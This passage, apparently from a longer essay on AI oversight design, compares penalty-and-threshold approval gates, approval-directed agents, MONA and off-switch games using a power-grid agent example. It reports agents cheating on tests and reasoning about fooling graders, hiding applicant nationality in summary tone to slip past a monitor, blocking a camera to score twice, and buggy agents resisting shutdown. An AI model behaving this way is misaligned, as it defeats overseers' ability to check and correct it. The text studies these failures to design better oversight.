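A second trigger can send some low-scoring actions to the approver before they happen. The agent could ask whenever an action affects something the impact formula doesn't cover. The orbital catalogs suggest this trigger, because most of the errors there came from a default rule that counted any object with an unrecognized status code as still in orbit. A version that made no claim about unrecognized codes found 208 discrepancies, and the full check confirmed them all. An impact measure has the same kind of default if it gives a score of zero to effects it has no term for. With the second trigger, the agent would have asked about the hospital if the formula had no entry for hospitals, but not if the designer had listed them as ordinary customers.

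Engineers who want backups to fail independently often build them to different designs. Downer explains that this helps less than simple calculations suggest, because different designs can still perform poorly under the same conditions. Backups that also use different inputs are usually better. For example, aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. In a hybrid, the description given to the operator could come from a separate simulator that reads the grid's sensors directly. A storm could still disrupt the sensors and the agent together, but an error in the agent's model would no longer reach the operator unchanged.

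Better information helps automated controls as well. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent, though the test doesn't show whether its remaining errors overlap less with people's.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Strigini and colleagues compare two ways of using a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. If readers study the film before they see the marks, the marks are less likely to bias them, but the reading takes longer. A grid operator could likewise look at the proposed action and the sensor readings, record a first opinion, and only then see the impact score and the agent's reasons. This would suit a maintenance request, but it would take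 too long in the last few minutes before a blackout.

In the same paper's worked example, readers using the program miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Cutting the program's miss rate tenfold on easy cases lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7 percent, because they seldom need help with those cases. The same improvement on difficult cases, which make up a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1 percent. A hybrid's designer should therefore work hardest on scoring the actions that operators tend to misjudge, even if this hardly changes the measure's average accuracy.

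None of these changes guarantees independence, so the designer has to test for it. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. A grid company could plant several hundred different harmful actions in a simulator, record for each one whether the penalty would stop it and whether the operator would, and fill in the same four counts as in Anthropic's experiment. Bunn warns that these exercises hide shirking because guards know when one is under way. The company would therefore also need canaries during ordinary shifts.

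The test also has to include actions that score below τ. The live system would never show these to operators, but operators should judge them in the simulator to measure how many harmful actions they would have stopped if the agent had asked for approval.

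## Approval-directed agents and other designs with one rule in place of two

An agent that could predict an operator's refusal would leave the 3-megawatt hospital connected without taking up anyone's time, and it might not need an impact formula. Researchers have proposed several similar agents that use one rule to decide both how to act and when to ask.

### Predicting what the overseer would say

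Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014. His essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur chooses each action in three steps:

1. He lists the actions open to him.
2. For each one, he estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
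3. He takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh, the human overseer, does not normally rate anything. Arthur, the agent, predicts what Hugh would say, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. This predicted approval takes no human time and could cover every switching operation on a grid. Actual approval is a person's answer to an actual request, and it can include something the agent didn't know, such as that the hospital's backup generator failed this morning.

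Christiano says that the weaker of the two parties limits the quality of the agent's decisions, because the agent does only what looks good to both. He raises that limit by letting the imagined Hugh use assistants, powerful computers and a lot of time. But an agent can't predict the result of an inquiry that depends on facts it lacks. If it has never seen the tree-trimming records, it will still overload the line above the trees, even if it imagines an operator studying those records for a week.

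Christiano expects such an agent's mistakes to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do sloppy work, and people would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. In a later essay on Arbital, *Act based agents*, Christiano describes the right behavior as surrounded by a large "crater" of good-enough behaviors. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill or manipulate them. If it starts anywhere in the crater, it will ask questions and accept corrections, which should lead it toward the right behavior.

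### A second hybrid

Whether Arthur takes a risk depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should deduct very little for needless caution. If Hugh rated an unnecessary stop 0.995, Arthur would stop.

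This still relies on Arthur's estimate of the risk. If he wrongly put it at one in a million, he would cross. Christiano therefore advises that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur knows what Hugh wants. An agent that asked only when it was unsure would never ask when it was confidently wrong. Hugh can get Arthur to ask by poorly rating any large action he takes without asking, even if it turns out well.

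The result is a second kind of hybrid, with predicted approval governing small actions and actual approval governing large ones. On the grid, the agent's predictions might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Proposed action | Do it without asking | Ask first | Don't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move load to another line | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Disconnect the hospital to finish a repair | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
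| Cut 1,500 megawatts as lines fail | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The agent moves the load, leaves the hospital alone and asks about Cleveland and Akron. It doesn't need a "do nothing" baseline, and the designer doesn't have to waive a penalty of 60,300 points, because the imagined operator can see that the cut would save the rest of the grid.

The agent still has a version of the routing problem, since the same predictions determine both what it does and whether it asks. If it wrongly predicted that operators would approve of disconnecting the hospital, it would do so without asking. A designer could guard against this by keeping a fixed trigger, such as a 100-megawatt threshold or a list of protected customers, that forces a real request whatever the agent predicts.

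If the operator hasn't answered by the time the last line is about to fail, the agent could also do what it predicts she would have told it to. That seems better than treating every silence as consent, but nobody would check the prediction.

### Can the agent trust its imagined overseer?

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, alignment researcher Abram Demski (2018) explains the problem that predicted approval is meant to fix. An agent that tries to maximize the reward it receives gains by tampering with whatever delivers the reward, which researchers call wireheading. For example, a grid agent whose reward depends on reported outages could disable the reports.

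Designers can remove that incentive by having the agent judge its plans with its current scoring rule. If the rule counts actual outages, disabling the reports doesn't improve a plan's score. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the rule includes how much people like the result, because the agent can then gain by deceiving them. An approval-directed agent uses its model of the operator as she is now, before any deception, to predict how she would rate the act of deceiving her, and she would rate it very low.

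Demski still questions whether anyone can trust the learned model of the overseer, and how such agents can compete with agents that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, takes up both problems in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026). He points out that a capable agent would have to evaluate billions of plans, far more than people could rate, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer. The substitute may come to differ from the real person. It also brings the overseer's ignorance into the agent's thinking. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider an idea that no living person understands, and the substitute couldn't rate it either.

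Christiano partly answers the second problem in his essay on act-based agents, where he argues that overseers need only be "within striking distance" of their agents. He says that overseers can use other AI systems as assistants, and that it would be fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision an agent makes in seconds. An overseer could take that long to review plans for a new power line, but not to respond to an emergency.

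Christiano's plan for building such agents relied on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which uses AI assistants to strengthen the overseer and then trains a better agent from the result. Byrnes doubts that IDA would work very well but wants to keep the idea of approval direction. He defends it with an example of human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and would enjoy the praise. But as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and this counts against the plan before he acts on it. Byrnes reasons that if human brains can work this way, perhaps an AI could too.

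He concedes that other motives may outweigh the imagined disapproval and Alex may go ahead anyway. He asks whether this leads to a safe design and answers, "I don't know!" A commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Another worried that an AI might come to seek the approval of its own copies instead of people's.

Real requests could supply some of the missing correction, because the designer can compare each operator's answer with the agent's prediction. In the second hybrid, though, nearly all of those answers would concern large actions, so the designer would also need operators to rate a sample of small ones, much as auditors sample actions below τ.

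### Does maximizing approval bring goals back?

IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects objections from people who doubt that the approval-directed agent is a different kind of agent. One objection is that it still picks whichever action maximizes a score, so it might look for ways to trick the overseer. Another is that it may need parts that reason about goals in order to predict a person's reasoning, and those parts could eventually take over the whole system.

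Maximizing is a concern even without any scheming. Suppose the imagined operator rates 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but gives a perfect score to the remaining one, which is disastrous. An agent that takes the highest-rated plan will always choose the disastrous one, whereas an agent that picked at random would choose it only one time in 1,000.

Christiano replies that the agent's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Arthur would perform each calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings. IssaRice also records Christiano's argument that the agent rates single actions, so every step of a long scheme to deceive the overseer would have to look good by itself. This argument depends on how much counts as one action. Christiano wrote that the most important question for further work is probably whether people can build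 such an agent without goals appearing inside it.

Current systems give some reason for concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. Those agents were rewarded for high scores in training, so their behavior doesn't show that an agent guided by a model of the overseer would do the same. But developers would probably use similar training to build one.

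### MONA: short horizons and long-sighted approval

Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop agents from learning schemes that earn reward over several steps in ways people don't want and may not notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, instead trains the agent to maximize

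immediate reward + approval

for the current step alone. The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that pays off later unless the first step already looks good.

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests it never saw.

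In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made the loan decision from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant had $355 a year left after expenses. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary presented the finances favorably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary emphasized the lack of spare income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

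The third setting was a gridworld in which an agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. In an invented example where the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 25, the honest route earns 0.90 and the cheating route earns 1.75. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so a MONA agent has no reason to do it. When the researchers let the agent optimize over more steps, it began to cheat. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find settings with good performance and no cheating.

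The basis for approval matters a great deal. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to pass nationality through its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using the results it produces. A grid company would naturally want to train its agent on simulated results, but using those results as the approval would reward the agent for plans that merely look good in the simulator. The company can still use a simulator to check a command before the agent carries it out.

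In a follow-up, *MONA three month later*, the team reported that in one run they had accidentally rewarded the loan agent *for* mentioning nationality, but it hid nationality anyway. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention it. They also started the gridworld agent with a policy that already cheated, and training with MONA removed the cheating.

MONA doesn't prevent harmful tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. The team's example is AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but proved brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch and fix most cheating.

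Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the gridworld's perfect overseer with one learned from examples. In the original team's data, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most results came from a single run. It therefore remains unclear whether a learned overseer can prevent cheating while still letting the agent do its task, the same doubt that Demski and Byrnes raised.

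### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), uses a different single rule. The agent tries to maximize what the person values but doesn't know exactly what that is, and it treats the person's behavior as evidence.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. Like Nayebi's assistant, the robot can act, ask or switch itself off. Suppose a grid agent thinks a repair has a 90 percent chance of gaining the operators 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing them 60. If it acts, they gain an average of 9 − 6 = 3 points. If it does nothing, they gain 0. If it asks an operator who always knows best, she allows the good repairs and stops the bad ones, for an average gain of 9 points, 6 more than if it acts without asking.

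Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, asking them is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. The agent lets people switch it off because their decision is evidence about its objective.

Real questions take people's time, and real operators make mistakes. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, h the size of the harm, c the chance that the operator would stop a harmful action, and k the cost of a question. If the operator allows every good action, an agent that would otherwise go ahead should ask when

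p · h · c > k

This rule serves the same purpose as the authorization threshold. With k at 1, the agent should ask about the repair above if the operator catches 90 percent of harmful actions, because 0.1 × 60 × 0.9 = 5.4, which is more than k. A routine switching operation with a one in a thousand chance of doing 10 points of harm gives 0.009, which is less than k, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Unlike τ, the rule takes into account the chance and size of harm, so a hospital can count for more than a shopping mall that uses the same power.

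The same objective can also prevent many of the side effects that the penalty is meant to prevent. If a vase is equally likely to be worth 20 points to its owner or nothing, breaking it loses 10 points on average, so the agent wouldn't break it for a shortcut worth one point. Besides being uncertain about what people want, the agent has to believe that they have usually arranged things roughly the way they want them. An agent that thought any change to a room was as likely to please the owner as to annoy them would expect no loss on average from rearranging the furniture.

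A penalty can also come from the agent's model of how people judge proposals. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), an assistant assumes that large changes are harder for people to evaluate. Its simplest planner that adapts to each person puts the chance of acceptance at

P(accept) = σ(κ[gain − ρd²])

where d is the distance between the proposal and the current state, ρ sets how quickly distance puts the person off, κ sets how consistently they choose, and σ converts the result to a probability. With κ at 1 and ρ at 0.1, a proposal that gains 5 points at a distance of 8 has a 20 percent chance of acceptance and is worth 1 point on average. One that gains 3 points at a distance of 2 has a 93 percent chance and is worth 2.8, so the assistant proposes the smaller change. The term ρd² looks just like an impact penalty, though it reflects the difficulty of judging a change and says nothing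 about harm.

These games are hard to solve, but Overman and Bayati describe a recent system, AssistanceZero, as the first scalable method for doing so. It helped people build in the video game Minecraft, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

The off-switch result depends on the agent being uncertain about what people want and on the person being sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that is overconfident about what people want wouldn't offer a grid operator one either, but an extremely uncertain agent would be of little use. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended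 the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can cause harm. A risky action earns 2 points for half of users and loses 50 for the rest, while a safe action always earns 1. One agent in ten has a sign error and counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In 5 percent of cases a faulty agent serves a user whom the action harms, and those cases alone lower the average by 2.5 points, more than the other cases can make up. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent believes that continuing is good for every kind of user and so has no reason to obey an instruction to stop.

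When Carey instead hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown command, people can earn an average of 0.9 points. Even then, the agent may avoid the situation where people might give the command, if it can. Carey argues that safety should rest on one small module that people have checked, because nobody can check everything an agent believes about human values. A hybrid's approval gate could be such a module if it ran outside the agent.

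An agent can also stop asking without any bug. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes "fully updated deference", in which an agent has learned all it can and so has no uncertainty left. If it has wrongly concluded that you love vanilla ice cream, your request for chocolate won't change its mind. Another problem arises when the game is repeated. Over 100 rounds, an agent whose first proposal prompts an order to shut down does better by staying on and proposing something else. The paper's fix is to give the person a third answer, "wait", so that "shut down" means that nothing else is worth trying.

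Better information on the agent's side can have the same effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that deletes files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, but only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running code for the wrong version can crash the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, but 1.75 if it runs code for the older version at once and asks only about code for the newer one, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the agent ask less. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had seen, it could safely leave the decision to her, which is another reason to design the content of requests carefully.

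Freedman and Gleave reply to critics that people may not want strict deference, since the agent would constantly ask them questions. Most of the disobedient agents in their examples also pause or do something cautious, so they would still avoid immediate catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying orders. These replies are reasonable, but they assume that the agent's uncertainty is accurate, and Carey's faulty agent cannot tell that its own uncertainty is inaccurate.

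### Comparison with the penalty and threshold

Nayebi's ranked utilities also replace two rules with one objective, but that objective keeps an explicit impact term, and the agent asks before every action. The designs in the table differ more from the hybrid. MONA is a training method for agents, so it could supply the small-action layer in either of the first two columns.

| | Penalty and threshold | Predicted approval with real requests | Assistance game |
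|---|---|---|---|
| What people must specify | Baseline, impact formula, λ and τ | Whose approval counts, example ratings and when to ask | Possible preferences, a model of human error and the cost of a question |
| With a tired overseer | Harmful requests get through | The agent may learn careless ratings | The agent may stop asking |
| In unfamiliar situations | It asks if the formula gives a high score | It guesses from familiar cases | It asks if it recognizes its own uncertainty |
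| What an outsider can audit | Scores and the approval log | Predictions against real ratings | The agent's beliefs, with difficulty |

The specifications differ more in difficulty than in length. Engineers can write down a count of disconnected megawatts in an afternoon, but a model of human error is much harder to specify. According to *The Veto Variable*, nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational they are from behavior without further assumptions. A long run of approvals doesn't show whether an operator is reading the requests, and an assistance agent that assumes she is reading them will become less cautious.

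If the agent correctly assumes that the approver is tired, it will make the repair above without asking. In the load model, her fatigue lowers the value of asking from 5.4 points to 0.6, which is less than the one point the agent loses by asking. This spares her useless interruptions, but it removes the check entirely. A hybrid would keep sending her requests, and she might still catch one mistake in ten.

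The greatest advantage of predicted approval over a human approver is that its quality doesn't decline during a shift. Its weakness is that it depends on the ratings used to train it. Christiano's rule calls for Hugh's opinion after hours of thought, while the people in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each action. An agent trained on ratings like theirs would learn to predict an overseer who barely looks, and would apply that standard to every action. A company would do better to train it on fewer ratings, made by rested operators with time to study each case.

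In unfamiliar situations, the hybrid does better when the action is visibly large. An agent that has never seen a cascading blackout will still ask before cutting 1,500 megawatts, because it can count megawatts without understanding what people would think. The other two designs are more likely to handle small actions with unusual consequences well. An agent that imagines an operator's reaction may predict an objection to disconnecting a dialysis clinic, even if nobody ever rated one, because a clinic resembles a hospital. A formula with no entry for clinics would count only the megawatts.

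An outside auditor would find the hybrid easiest to check. She could recalculate the score of any logged action and confirm that everything above τ had an approval, without relying on the agent's own account. With predicted approval, she couldn't recalculate the rating from a formula, but she could show a sample of actions to experienced operators, give them several hours, and see how often they disagree with the agent. In an assistance game, whether the agent should have asked depends on what it believed at that moment about people's preferences, their mistakes and the burden of interrupting them. She couldn't tell from the log of requests whether a missing request reflected sound judgment or a sign error like Carey's.
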